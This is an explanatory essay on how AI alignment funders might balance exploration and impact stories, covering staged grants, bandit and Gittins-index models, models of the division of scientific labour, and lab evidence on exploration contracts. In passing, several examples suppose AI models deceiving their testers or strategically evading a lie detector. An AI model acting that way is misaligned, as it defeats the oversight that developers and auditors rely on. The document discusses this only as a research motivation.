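# Exploration budgets, staged review and revisable theories of change in AI alignment funding

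## The dispute over impact stories and the three compromises

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. It ranges from mathematics about idealised agents to experiments on today's commercial chatbots. Large foundations such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) fund some of it through grants to universities and non-profits, and governments fund it through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ their own teams. Small funds cover individuals' living costs while they try out an idea.

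Most of these funders do not want knowledge for its own sake. They want to lower the chance that advanced AI does great harm, so they have a reason to ask each applicant how the work would do that. A full answer is a theory of change: a stated chain of steps from a piece of work to the result it is meant to bring about, with the assumptions each step needs. A short one might run like this:

1. A researcher builds a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false.
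2. The detector still works on later and more capable models.
3. AI companies run it before release and catch a model that deceives its testers.
4. The company that catches such a model retrains it or holds it back, so fewer deceptive systems go into use.

The researcher controls only the first step. The second step works only if lying looks much the same inside different models, and the fourth works only if a company under commercial pressure acts on a warning.

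Few people write out a full theory of change. One researcher who asked about this on the Effective Altruism Forum had seen diagrams from only two research organisations, and a reply reported that many leaders think they already plan well enough without writing one. Grant applications more often contain an impact story, a short, informal theory of change that may be only a paragraph long. The dispute is over whether a funder should require an impact story before paying.

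### For and against asking

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika made an early and thorough case for asking researchers to write down how their work would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). They also wanted researchers to say whether the work would make AI systems more capable in general. This matters because a project can be labelled safety research and still speed up what its funder is worried about.

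Critics can make the same demand of a whole field. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* examines the impact stories for interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside AI models, one by one. It rejects nearly all of them, including the claims that interpretability will help predict future systems and that it will let auditors catch deceptive models. One reader objected to the whole procedure, arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that a more principled understanding of deep learning is reason enough to do the work. The same reader conceded that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability, which suggests that impact stories do have some bearing on who should work on what.

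Richard Ngo, a researcher who formerly worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, pressed the objection further in December 2025 in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In that piece, a Google DeepMind team explained why it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of work closer to safety problems. Ngo was sceptical of the reasoning from theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs because he thought it steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from "open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths". In a version he called provocative, he held that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He gave the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before having the theory, and considering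 only plans that would work within ten years.

This is weak evidence, since Newton and Darwin are on the list because they succeeded. The list omits people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing, and a funder has to pay for them too. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, a proposal for tying basic science to practical ends, lists scientists who did have practical aims. Pasteur worked on microorganisms partly to solve public health problems, Maxwell on electromagnetism partly to improve transmission cables, and Shannon on information theory partly to secure wartime communications. Neither list is a representative sample, so together they show that great work has been done both with and without a practical use in mind, but not how often either happens.

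Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied on different grounds. Ngo had complained of a "marginalist" generation that no longer aspired to solve the problem, and had listed model evaluations, forecasting, alarming demonstrations and policy bills among its products. Shah answered that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from marginal approaches, so anyone who thinks they can win should lean towards them. He named several that he thought could be what prevents a catastrophe, such as monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He granted that people might not know in advance that these approaches would work.

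Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" and distinguished between kinds of work he had lumped together. Some work is useful mainly because it persuades politicians and company leaders, and some is meant to make models safer through engineering. He wanted more science, by which he meant work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a solution holds. Shah kept his position and pointed out that "engineering" in this sense covers much of what most people call science, including much academic research.

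By the end, the exchange had moved from Newton to whether engineering-type safety work helps. Shah thinks such work is, taken together, substantially good in expectation, even though any one community within the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse. Ngo is unsure whether most of it helps, harms or has no net effect, and trusts only work that aims at something principled. This disagreement probably explains more than the history of science does about why they view impact stories so differently. Asking for a plausible account of how ordinary work reduces risk is a sensible filter if such accounts are roughly reliable. If they are mostly wrong even about whether the work helps or harms, the filter selects for little besides plausibility.

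A third participant, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency, accepted Ngo's description of how discoveries happen but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that curiosity was also the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives took over, so it helped to create the risk. He would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it, and says they are unlikely to allow a system into use until such a problem is solved. Illegible problems are obscure to them and so don't delay a system's use. A researcher who solves a legible problem out of curiosity may therefore remove the last visible reason for caution while illegible problems remain.

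Ngo answered that early AI researchers really had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field paused that effort when deep learning offered clearer numbers to improve. He admitted that this kind of story is easy to construct after the fact. Dai is still right that a funder who asks nothing about impact has made a choice about it, because curiosity-driven work can do harm as well as achieve nothing. Ngo's argument is a reason not to demand the whole chain from research to impact at the start, but it does not show that researchers cannot say what an experiment would reveal, which is a much smaller thing to ask.

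### Three ways to split the difference

An exploration budget is money, staff time or computing power that a funder reserves for exploration and cannot move to other uses. Exploration is work done mainly to learn whether a direction is worth pursuing, while exploitation is work on a direction already believed to be good. The closest thing to a direct argument for such a budget in alignment comes from a forum contributor who draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. On this reading of Kuhn, physicists made progress by filling gaps in their own models, while nutrition researchers, who went straight to the question of what people should eat, accumulated much less knowledge. The contributor concludes that "a good portion" of alignment researchers should not be tied to specific theories of change, and that a funder can reasonably pay someone for solving an open problem without knowing what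 the solution is for. But the contributor also argues that some researchers should still start from the outcome and work backwards, citing virologists who followed the questions that suited their molecular tools and neglected how viruses travel through the air.

Another forum writer reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much money is available. When money is scarce, the writer argues, the main danger is funding the wrong things, and when it is plentiful, the danger is passing over good things that do not fit the application form. The writer therefore proposes "uncorrelated bets", which are grants to approaches that differ in their basic assumptions and in what they count as knowledge, so that they do not all fail for the same reason. Much of this money would go through regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals their own budgets to spend as they see fit. But a bet can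 be uncorrelated with the rest of the portfolio simply because it has no real chance of working. Diversity is worth paying for only among projects that each have some chance, and the writer does not say how a funder would identify them.

Neither writer names a percentage. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team agrees that "some fraction of the field" should do curiosity-driven work, but also gives no number. The team suspects the present fraction is too high because researchers enjoy such work. No alignment funder appears to publish a fixed exploration share. Many funders sympathise with hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few large successes are expected to make up for the rest. This differs from setting aside a share for exploration, because a funder can back long shots and still require an impact story for each one.

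Staged review means funding a project in steps, with a decision to continue, change or stop before each larger step. Each decision point, with its criteria, is a gate, and a tranche is a part of the grant that the funder releases only when stated conditions are met. The compromise is to leave the impact question out of the first step and ask it when the grantee wants to expand the project. The writer on uncorrelated bets proposes something close to this, in which the funder settles the criteria when making the grant instead of at application, reviews the work after six to twelve months, and expands whatever has shown unexpected value. The proposal is a sketch, as the writer acknowledges.

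Other proposals place the gate elsewhere. The contributor who cites Kuhn would ask for a theory of change whenever the work is likely to increase what AI systems can do, however small the grant, but would not require one for harmless, curiosity-driven work. This rule answers Dai's worry more directly than one based on grant size, although someone has to judge the danger before the results are in. Another proposal advises private donors to support work that generalist grantmakers cannot yet assess, including projects that need money until an institution can understand them. This puts the gate between two funders, so neither has to run the whole process.

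In the last compromise, the researcher and funder treat the theory of change as a hypothesis, test its steps and revise it. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* describes a loose version called "use-inspired basic research", a term from Donald Stokes's 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear engineers can make one because they can draw on nuclear physics, and the US regulator can require a new reactor design to have a theoretical core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for advanced AI. The paper therefore proposes that basic researchers take inspiration from a future safety case and look for the knowledge it lacks, while remaining free to change direction. Their findings then make both the safety case and the account of why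 the research matters more exact.

The proposal is explicit about how scientists should work together and silent about grants. It also leaves the content of those safety cases for later, so it gives a researcher a destination without saying what result would show that the road was wrong. (Ngo, as it happens, had put safety cases on his list of work that does not aspire to solve the problem.)

The DeepMind team is more definite about testing. It recommends checking progress with a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal, and replacing the task when it stops tracking that goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly on a test and miss strategic deception. The broad theory of change usually stays the same during a project while the proxy task changes. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*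 objects that if researchers judge work by such tasks, they will keep the work that scores well, which may not be the work that produced understanding. Poor tests therefore also limit how well researchers can revise a hypothesis about impact.

### One odd idea under five sets of rules

Suppose a researcher, Petra, suspects that the order in which a neural network learns things leaves marks in the finished network, like growth rings in a tree. She wants £40,000 to spend six months looking for them. She can say exactly what she would learn, but she can't honestly say how it would make AI safer.

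A foundation that applies full scrutiny asks her for the chain. She writes one in which the marks reveal hidden goals and companies act on the discovery. The reviewers rightly find it thin and refuse funding. If the marks exist and would have been useful, this is a missed good project, meaning one that would have succeeded but was refused or stopped at a gate. The foundation will probably never learn of its mistake, because nobody ran the experiment.

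A patron who applies no scrutiny gives her £640,000 for three years because she is obviously able. She may find something wonderful. She may also discover in the fourth month that there are no marks and drift to another puzzle, or find a way to train models faster and publish it. Nobody has agreed to check on her work at any point during the grant.

If the foundation sets aside £1 million of its £10 million as an exploration budget, closed to ordinary applications, Petra competes for it against other odd ideas. She wins her £40,000 on her ability and the quality of the experiment, and cannot lose it to a polished proposal with a better impact story. But the rule settles only how much the foundation will spend without justification. It doesn't help the foundation decide whether to fund a team when she asks for one in the seventh month.

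Under staged review, the foundation gives her the same £40,000 and tells her the terms of the next decision upfront. If the marks turn up in two different models, she may ask for £600,000, and when she does, she must name a safety problem they could help with. The first grant provides what economists call value of information, the expected gain from being able to decide after learning something instead of before. If there are no marks, the foundation has lost £40,000 but kept the £600,000. The rule specifies when she must name a safety problem, but not what happens if her answer, given in good faith, turns out to be false.

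Petra argued for the larger grant on the grounds that auditors could use the marks to tell when a model had picked up a hidden goal. Her argument assumed that the marks survive later training. Suppose she tests this and finds that they fade. If the foundation treats her argument as a promise, she has broken it, so she has an incentive to leave that test until last. If both sides agreed to treat it as a hypothesis, she owes the foundation the test, an honest report and a changed plan. Perhaps the marks can still help trace which training data gave a model a dangerous skill, or perhaps she should stop. The two sides need to have agreed beforehand which results would end the project, because otherwise she could keep amending her theory of change and it would never fail.

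The foundation could adopt any one of these rules alone. For example, it could reserve a tenth of its money for odd ideas and still hold every other grantee strictly to the original application, or it could require a justification for all spending and let every grantee revise theirs each spring.

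## How much to spend on exploration: what the models say

The foundation that reserves a tenth of its money for odd ideas could just as well have reserved a hundredth, or half. Statisticians and economists study this kind of choice with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull brings in some money and some information about that machine only. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but sampling them all means spending much of the evening on bad machines. In research funding, each machine is a research agenda (a line of work with its own questions and methods), and each pull is a year of funding.

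*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes the same tension inside organisations. March counts search, experimentation and play as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. An organisation that only explores collects undeveloped ideas and becomes good at none of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a method worse than others it never tried.

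March also argued that learning from experience favours exploitation, because its results come sooner, are more certain and are easier to trace to the decision that produced them. An organisation that moves its money each year towards whatever has visibly worked will therefore drift towards exploitation without anyone deciding to. It also gets better at the familiar activity, which makes the unfamiliar one look even worse. This is a reason to fix an exploration budget in advance and protect it, whatever its size.

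### A reserved share in numbers

Suppose a known agenda yields 1 unit of progress a year if it gets the whole budget. An untried agenda yields 3 units a year with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and one year of work on it reveals which. The untried agenda yields 0.6 units a year on average, so a funder with one year left should fund the known one.

With more time, the knowledge is worth something. In one case out of five the funder switches for good and gets 3 units a year, and in the other four the funder goes back to 1. The average from the second year onwards is 1.4. With N years left, spending the whole first year's budget on the untried agenda therefore gives

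0.6 + 1.4(N − 1)

units in total, against N units from staying put. Exploring costs 0.4 units once and gains 0.4 in each later year, so it pays only when N exceeds 2.

Suppose that a fraction f of the budget is enough to gain the same knowledge in the same year, while the rest stays with the known agenda. The loss from testing falls from 0.4 to 0.4f, and exploring is worthwhile when N exceeds 1 + f. A funder who can run the test on a tenth of the budget therefore needs just over 1.1 years left. A smaller test reduces the required time more for long shots. If the untried agenda has a 2% chance of working instead of 20%, a test that uses the whole budget is worthwhile only with more than 24.5 years left, but a test that uses a tenth is worthwhile with more than about 3.4 years left.

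This formal case for a small reserved share depends heavily on the small share buying the same knowledge as quickly as the full budget would. If spending a tenth of the money makes learning ten times slower, the test takes ten years and is worthwhile only when N exceeds 11. The funder would then do better to put all its money into the test and finish it sooner. A small share therefore suits questions that one or two people can answer quickly, such as whether Petra's growth rings exist, but not an agenda that produces no results until fifty people have spent years building the tools.

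It also takes time to put a good result to use, because someone has to hire a team and companies have to adopt what the team produces. If this scale-up takes L years, during which the funder still gets only 1 unit a year, exploring is worthwhile when N exceeds 1 + f + L. Cutting f from a half to a tenth lowers this threshold by 0.4 years, which a five-month delay in scale-up would cancel.

Short AI timelines weaken the case for exploration by reducing N. A timeline here is a forecast of when AI systems will be so powerful that alignment research has to be finished and in use. A funder who expects such systems in three years and thinks scale-up takes two should not spend even a tenth of the budget on exploration, because the threshold for N at that share is 3.1 years. If AI tools speed up research, L may shrink along with N, but the adoption part of the delay depends on people in companies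 and governments.

Few funders are sure of N, though, and uncertainty favours spending only a small share on exploration. Suppose there is an even chance that 2 or 12 years remain, with the same two-year delay. Testing with a tenth of the budget loses 0.04 units of progress if 2 years remain and gains 3.56 if 12 do. On these numbers, a funder should run the test even if the chance of having 12 years is only 2%. But this assumes that a unit of progress is equally valuable in both cases. A funder who thinks work matters far more if time is short, because fewer people will be doing it, should give the small loss more weight.

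### The chance of another year

The Gittins index gives each agenda a single number that includes the value of what a funder would learn from it. The number is the guaranteed yearly payoff at which the funder would be indifferent between taking the guarantee for ever and trying the agenda first, with the valuable option of switching to the guarantee later. The statistician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that always choosing the agenda with the highest index is the best policy if the agendas are independent, they don't change while left alone, and the funder discounts each further year by the same factor.

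Call the guaranteed payoff λ and the discount factor β, so that a unit next year is worth β units now. Taking the guarantee for ever is worth λ/(1 − β). Trying the untried agenda brings 0.6 in the first year, and from then on either 3 a year (with probability 0.2) or λ a year (with probability 0.8). The funder is indifferent when

λ/(1 − β) = 0.6 + β(0.2 × 3 + 0.8λ)/(1 − β).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − β and collecting the terms in λ gives

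λ = 0.6/(1 − 0.8β).

At a discount factor of 0.9, the untried agenda's index is about 2.14, more than twice the known agenda's index of 1. At 0.5 it is exactly 1, so the funder has no reason to prefer either agenda. At zero it falls to 0.6, the untried agenda's average.

Economists usually explain discounting by impatience or interest rates, but an alignment funder can read β as the chance, each year, that there will be another year in which to use the result. A β of 0.9 then means ten years on average and 0.5 means two, which is why the break-even point is 0.5 here and was N = 2 above. An agenda's index can therefore fall by more than half because the funder expects fewer years, without any bad news about the research.

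Testing with only part of the budget also helps when there is a scale-up delay. If the delay is L years, a test that uses a fraction f of the budget is worthwhile when β^(1 + L)/(1 − β) is greater than f. At β = 0.5 and a two-year delay, a test that takes more than a quarter of the budget is not worthwhile. With the same delay, a test that takes a tenth is worthwhile until β falls just below 0.4. The formula assumes the same risk every year, which few forecasts of AI progress would support.

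Some popular rules for bandit problems ignore this sort of deadline. Upper confidence bound rules, for example, rank each option by an optimistic estimate that includes a bonus for options that have been tried little. In simulations, Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, found that rules that do very well for an infinitely patient decision-maker, including these, can fall short once the future is discounted. Rules that gave more weight to the cost of exploring did better. A funder who may have five years therefore gains little from a guarantee that a method will eventually find the best option.

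### Why a field can explore too little

Even if a single funder uses the right discount factor and works out how much to explore, its field as a whole can still explore too little. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with the late eighteenth-century dispute over phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed burning things gave off. Suppose the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 until an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the balance. If every chemist followed the evidence, all of them would have worked on phlogiston before the experiment and none after it. Each would have behaved rationally, but anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some of them working on each side throughout.

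Kitcher made this exact with a story about a molecule whose structure everybody wants to know. Method I has better prospects than Method II, so every chemist picks Method I. But the chance that a method succeeds depends on how many people use it, and each extra person adds less than the one before. Kitcher wrote the chance for n workers as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. With N workers, and assuming for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to put on Method I is

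n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

Splitting the workforce is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. For example, suppose Method I has a ceiling of 60%, Method II has a ceiling of 20%, and k is 0.05. With 100 chemists, 39 should use Method II, which raises the community's chance of success to about 74%, from about 60% if everyone used Method I. With only 20 chemists, all of them should use Method I.

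The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of people to make progress, which Kitcher modelled with a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. On that curve, the community should split when each method needs less than half the workforce to reach its full potential. If each needs the whole workforce, the community should concentrate on the better one. Small fields therefore have more reason than large ones to concentrate, and a reserved share that keeps five agendas just below critical mass may be worse than no reserve.

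Scientists who want only the truth all crowd onto the best-supported theory. Kitcher's proposed remedy was scientists who want credit. As the forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* summarises it, they have a reason to take up a neglected but plausible hypothesis, because a pioneer stands to gain more recognition. The remedy needs a community that can recognise success, and Kitcher's model assumes that anyone can tell whether a proposed structure for the molecule is correct.

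Funders can also leave exploration to one another. In the earlier example of two agendas, suppose the untried one now has a 10% chance of yielding 3 and four years remain. A funder acting alone gives up 0.7 units to run the test and gains an expected 0.6 over the next three years, so the test isn't worthwhile. If ten such funders can all see the result, one test still gives up 0.7 units but gains them an expected 6.0 in total. Yet none of the ten has a reason to run it. Even when the test would be worthwhile for each funder alone, each would rather wait for another to run it.

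In a laboratory game where all players could use what any one of them learned, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), *Bandits in the lab*, found behaviour consistent with strategic free-riding. Contrary to the game's socially best solution, subjects also switched back and forth often, and some explored alone as "lonely pioneers". It would be unwise to count on such pioneers among professional grantmakers, but they may explain why free-riding is less severe in practice than in theory.

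A third difficulty arises even if nobody is selfish. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built models in 2007 and 2010 in which researchers learn from one another's results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later re-ran them under a wider range of conditions (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). In the 2007 version, every researcher knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better and gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, following Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

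When everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck with B can persuade the whole group to drop it. Nobody then collects the data on B that would reveal the mistake. A group in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results takes longer to agree but more often ends up with B. Zollman called this second pattern "transient diversity", meaning that people keep trying different options long enough to learn about them, and then stop. They need to stop because otherwise some researchers would keep using the worse option. He found that stubborn initial beliefs can have the same benefit as limited communication.

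Zollman's real-life example was peptic ulcers. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers gave up the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, though it later proved right. The usual explanation is that they were swayed by a large study by a gastroenterologist named Palmer, who found no bacteria in the human stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) checks this received view through digital analysis of texts. The story illustrates the model well, but a single contested episode can't show how often science goes wrong in this way.

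The case for communicating less is weaker under other model settings. Rosenstock and colleagues found that with ten researchers, the sparse network's advantage fell below two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse network always found the better treatment and the fully connected one did so 99.12% of the time, but the sparse network took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected one took 20. The connected network would clearly be better for a field with a deadline. Sparse communication helped noticeably only where learning was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and nearly equal options. Alignment probably resembles those conditions more than medicine does. Transient diversity was still needed in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discussed, but they thought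 that more exploratory researchers or higher standards of evidence would secure it better than withholding data.

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, had already modelled more exploratory researchers and questioned the presumption that scientists do best when left alone. In their simulation, eight agents choose between an option that always pays 0 and a riskier one whose payoffs vary widely around an average of 1. Each agent usually takes the option with the best average payoff so far, based on its own and its neighbours' results, but tries the other with a small probability ε. When ε is low, agents who see only two neighbours do better than agents who see everyone. When ε is higher, agents who see everyone do better, because agents keep testing the unpopular option and everyone learns from the results. Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that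 encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve results. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, in this model too, the network had less effect when the better option was easier to recognise.

March reached a similar result without a bandit model. In his simulation, 50 members of an organisation and its official "code" hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. The members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code gradually adopts those of the members who are more accurate than it is. The organisation ends up knowing most when the code learns quickly and the members learn slowly, because members who conform at once no longer have different beliefs that could improve the code. In an alignment funder, the code would be something like the house view of which agendas matter, and if a new grant officer adopts that view in the first month, the funder loses a chance to improve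 it.

Funders can explore without ignoring their critics, however. *The Mix Matters*, which uses the same kind of bandit model, finds that moving towards a disagreeing peer's opinion harms inquiry only if researchers pursue whatever they currently think most likely to be true. A grantmaker can therefore agree that an agenda is unlikely to succeed and still pay for a test of it, as long as the money for tests isn't reserved for agendas thought likely to succeed.

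### What carries over to alignment

The gambler sees each payout at once, but an alignment funder sees papers, prototypes and scores on proxy tasks, while the payoff is a catastrophe that does not happen. Suppose the year of exploration ends in a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the agenda is good or bad, and that nobody ever learns more than that. A pass raises the untried agenda's chance of being good from 20% to 50%, so switching is still worthwhile, but the expected gain falls from 0.4 units a year to 0.16. If the test is right less than two-thirds of the time, it doesn't help, because the known agenda is the better choice even after a pass. A funder may therefore gain more by improving the test than by paying for extra agendas and judging them badly. The known agenda's yield of 1 is also a guess. If most established safety work does as little good as Ngo fears,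 a funder gives up less by exploring than the example suggests.

The example also assumes that an untried agenda does no harm, but Dai worried that curiosity-driven work can make matters worse. If a failed agenda does one unit of harm during its trial year, a test that uses the whole budget needs more than four years to be worthwhile, and a test that uses a tenth of it needs 1.3 years. A smaller grant does not reduce harm that continues after the funding stops, such as the harm from publishing a way to train more powerful models.

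The number of years that must remain before exploring pays changes as follows when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Whole budget | A tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 1.1 |
| Scale-up takes two years | 4 | 3.1 |
| Chance of success is 2% | 24.5 | 3.35 |
| Test is right 80% of the time | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Failure does one unit of harm in the trial year | 4 | 1.3 |
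| A tenth of the money learns at a tenth of the speed | 2 | 11 |

Nobody knows the true chance that a new alignment agenda will work, and estimates of 2% and 20% could both be reasonable. If a test uses the whole budget, switching between those estimates moves the threshold by 22.5 years, enough to settle the decision. If it uses a tenth of the budget, the threshold moves by 2.25 years, slightly more than it does with a two-year scale-up delay. The case for small tests therefore holds even when the odds are quite uncertain, but it depends on the condition shown in the last row.

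Correlation between agendas is a bigger problem. The foundation's £1 million would pay for 25 projects of Petra's size. If each had an independent 2% chance of finding something important, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. If all 25 rest on the same assumption, such as that a model's goals leave readable traces inside it, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance could be close to 2%. In that case the funder should run one test of the shared assumption and keep the rest of the money. Correlation also makes the Gittins index unreliable, because the index scores each agenda as if its results had no bearing on the others. That leaves only the weaker advice to choose tests whose results would change the estimated prospects of several agendas at once.

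A bandit problem also starts with a known list of machines, but much exploratory research is a search for agendas that nobody has listed, and bandit models don't estimate the value of finding them. March noted that new alternatives can appear and that the payoffs of old ones can shift. Both happen in alignment as AI systems change. A lie detector that works on this year's systems may fail on next year's, and an agenda that failed three years ago may work now. Because old results lose value faster than the bandit models assume, each test is worth less, but exploration has to continue. On balance, this favours a standing budget over a single round of unusual grants.

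Late results may be the most serious problem, and the models handle it best. In the models, exploration is worth less as the usable time shrinks. This follows from the fact that a discovery has to be put to use, so it holds without precise payoffs. It also implies that a funder with short timelines should first cut exploratory projects that would need years of scale-up, rather than quick ones whose results an existing team could use the next month.

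The free-riding argument also still holds, since it requires only that results are public and tests are costly. It implies that a funder should look at how much the whole field explores before setting its own share. If other foundations reserve nothing for exploration, one foundation may be right to reserve half its budget. Even if ten foundations each reserve a tenth, they may all fund the same fashionable long shot.

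None of the models gives a percentage that a foundation should spend on exploration. The Gittins index ranks agendas without setting a budget, and Kummerfeld and Zollman's ε is a probability for eight simulated agents with two options, so a funder can't read it as a share of a grants programme. For each project, the useful figures are the cost of the cheapest informative test and the time its result would take to reach the people who could act on it.

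## How funding terms change what researchers try

A foundation can reserve £1 million for exploration and still get very little of it. Its grantees choose what to work on each week, and if their next grant depends on showing results, many will pick work that is sure to produce them. An exploration budget therefore needs terms that make exploring a sensible choice for grantees.

### Paying for late success

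In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out what those terms would look like. He modeled a worker facing the simplest bandit problem, a choice between a known method and an untried one. The employer sees the results but not the method. The work lasts two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the worker can use either method or do nothing, which takes no effort and sometimes succeeds anyway. The employer announces at the start what the worker will earn for each sequence of results, and cannot impose fines.

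Suppose the known method succeeds 50% of the time and doing nothing succeeds 20% of the time. The untried method has a 40% chance of success at first, but one success would raise that to 90%. A researcher who uses the known method twice can expect one success. If she tries the new method, keeps it if it works and goes back to the known one if it doesn't, she can expect

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06 successes.

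The employer therefore wants her to explore.

Now suppose the employer uses ordinary pay for performance, at £1,000 per success. Exploring lowers the researcher's expected pay by £100 in the first period and raises it by £160 in the second, a net gain of £60. But an untried method is often harder work, and she would use it in the first period and, 40% of the time, in the second as well. If avoiding the extra effort is worth more than about £43 to her each time, she will stay with the known method. Paying for early success discourages her from exploring, because the known method is more likely to succeed in the first period.

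Manso's exploration contract pays nothing for a first-period success alone. In this example, it could pay £3,000 for two successes in a row, £1,000 for a failure followed by a success, and nothing otherwise. Using the known method twice still earns £1,000 on average, but exploring now earns an average of £1,380. The researcher would therefore accept extra effort worth up to £271 each time she explores. The £1,000 for a success after a failure keeps her working in the second period, and is just enough if a period's work with the known method takes effort she values at £300.

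Under this contract, a failure followed by a success earns £1,000, while a success followed by a failure earns nothing. The order matters because someone using the known method has a 25% chance of succeeding and then failing, while an explorer has only a 4% chance.

The same reasoning can justify paying for failure. If the untried method has only a 20% chance of working the first time, a researcher who tries it is less likely to succeed twice than one who uses the known method (18% against 25%) and much more likely to fail early (80% against 50%). Early failure is then the better evidence of exploration, and if the known method is tempting enough, the cheapest contract rewards it directly. The employer still has to hold back a large reward for later success, because otherwise researchers could collect the reward for failure by doing nothing.

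In the model, the threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages idleness but also pushes people towards the known method. An employer worried mainly about idleness should dismiss people more readily than their prospects alone would justify, while one worried mainly about people playing safe should keep them on even when letting them go would save money. Which danger is greater among alignment researchers is an empirical question, though people who take a pay cut to work on a problem they think urgent are probably more likely to play safe than to do nothing.

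### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Their subjects ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, the price, the lemonade's colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

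Ederer and Manso randomly assigned subjects to different pay schemes. The fixed wage paid 50 francs (the experiment's currency) per period, pay for performance paid half of all profits, and the exploration contract paid half of the profits from the last ten periods only. Two more groups had the exploration contract, but their experiment would end after ten periods if they had made less than 800 francs. Subjects in one of these groups would then receive 250 francs, which the experimenters called a golden parachute.

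| Terms | Subjects | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | At the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Pay for performance | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration contract | 47 | 82% | about 80% |
| Exploration contract with threat | 71 | 47% | 45% of those who got that far |
| The same with golden parachute | 78 | 59% | 65% of those who got that far |

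The exploration contract also produced the highest average profit, 111 francs per period against 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for pay for performance. Subjects on the fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring, but they explored less systematically. Only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% under the exploration contract. Tolerating failure was therefore less effective alone than when combined with a later reward.

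The termination result is probably the most useful for funders. Adding the threat of termination cut early exploration from 82% to 47%, which eliminated the benefit of the exploration contract. Ederer and Manso note that this depends on where they set the threshold, since subjects could reach 800 francs without leaving the business district. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have had the opposite effect. The evidence for the parachute is weaker. It increased early exploration, but its advantage in finding the school was no longer statistically significant when Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten periods, including those whose experiment ended then.

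More risk-averse subjects explored less than others under pay for performance and under the threat of termination. Under the plain exploration contract, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. This matters for a funder that mostly supports early-career researchers without savings or a permanent post, because they have good reason to be cautious.

Still, the task took about an hour, and every subject who explored was looking for something that existed. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the National University of Singapore and ECUST registered *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which covers the three main treatments and was scheduled to run from March 2025 to April 2026. The registry lists it as ongoing.

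### Two ways to fund a biologist

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. By his own account, his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results by the renewal date. But Capecchi, like Newton and Darwin, is a good example only because he succeeded.

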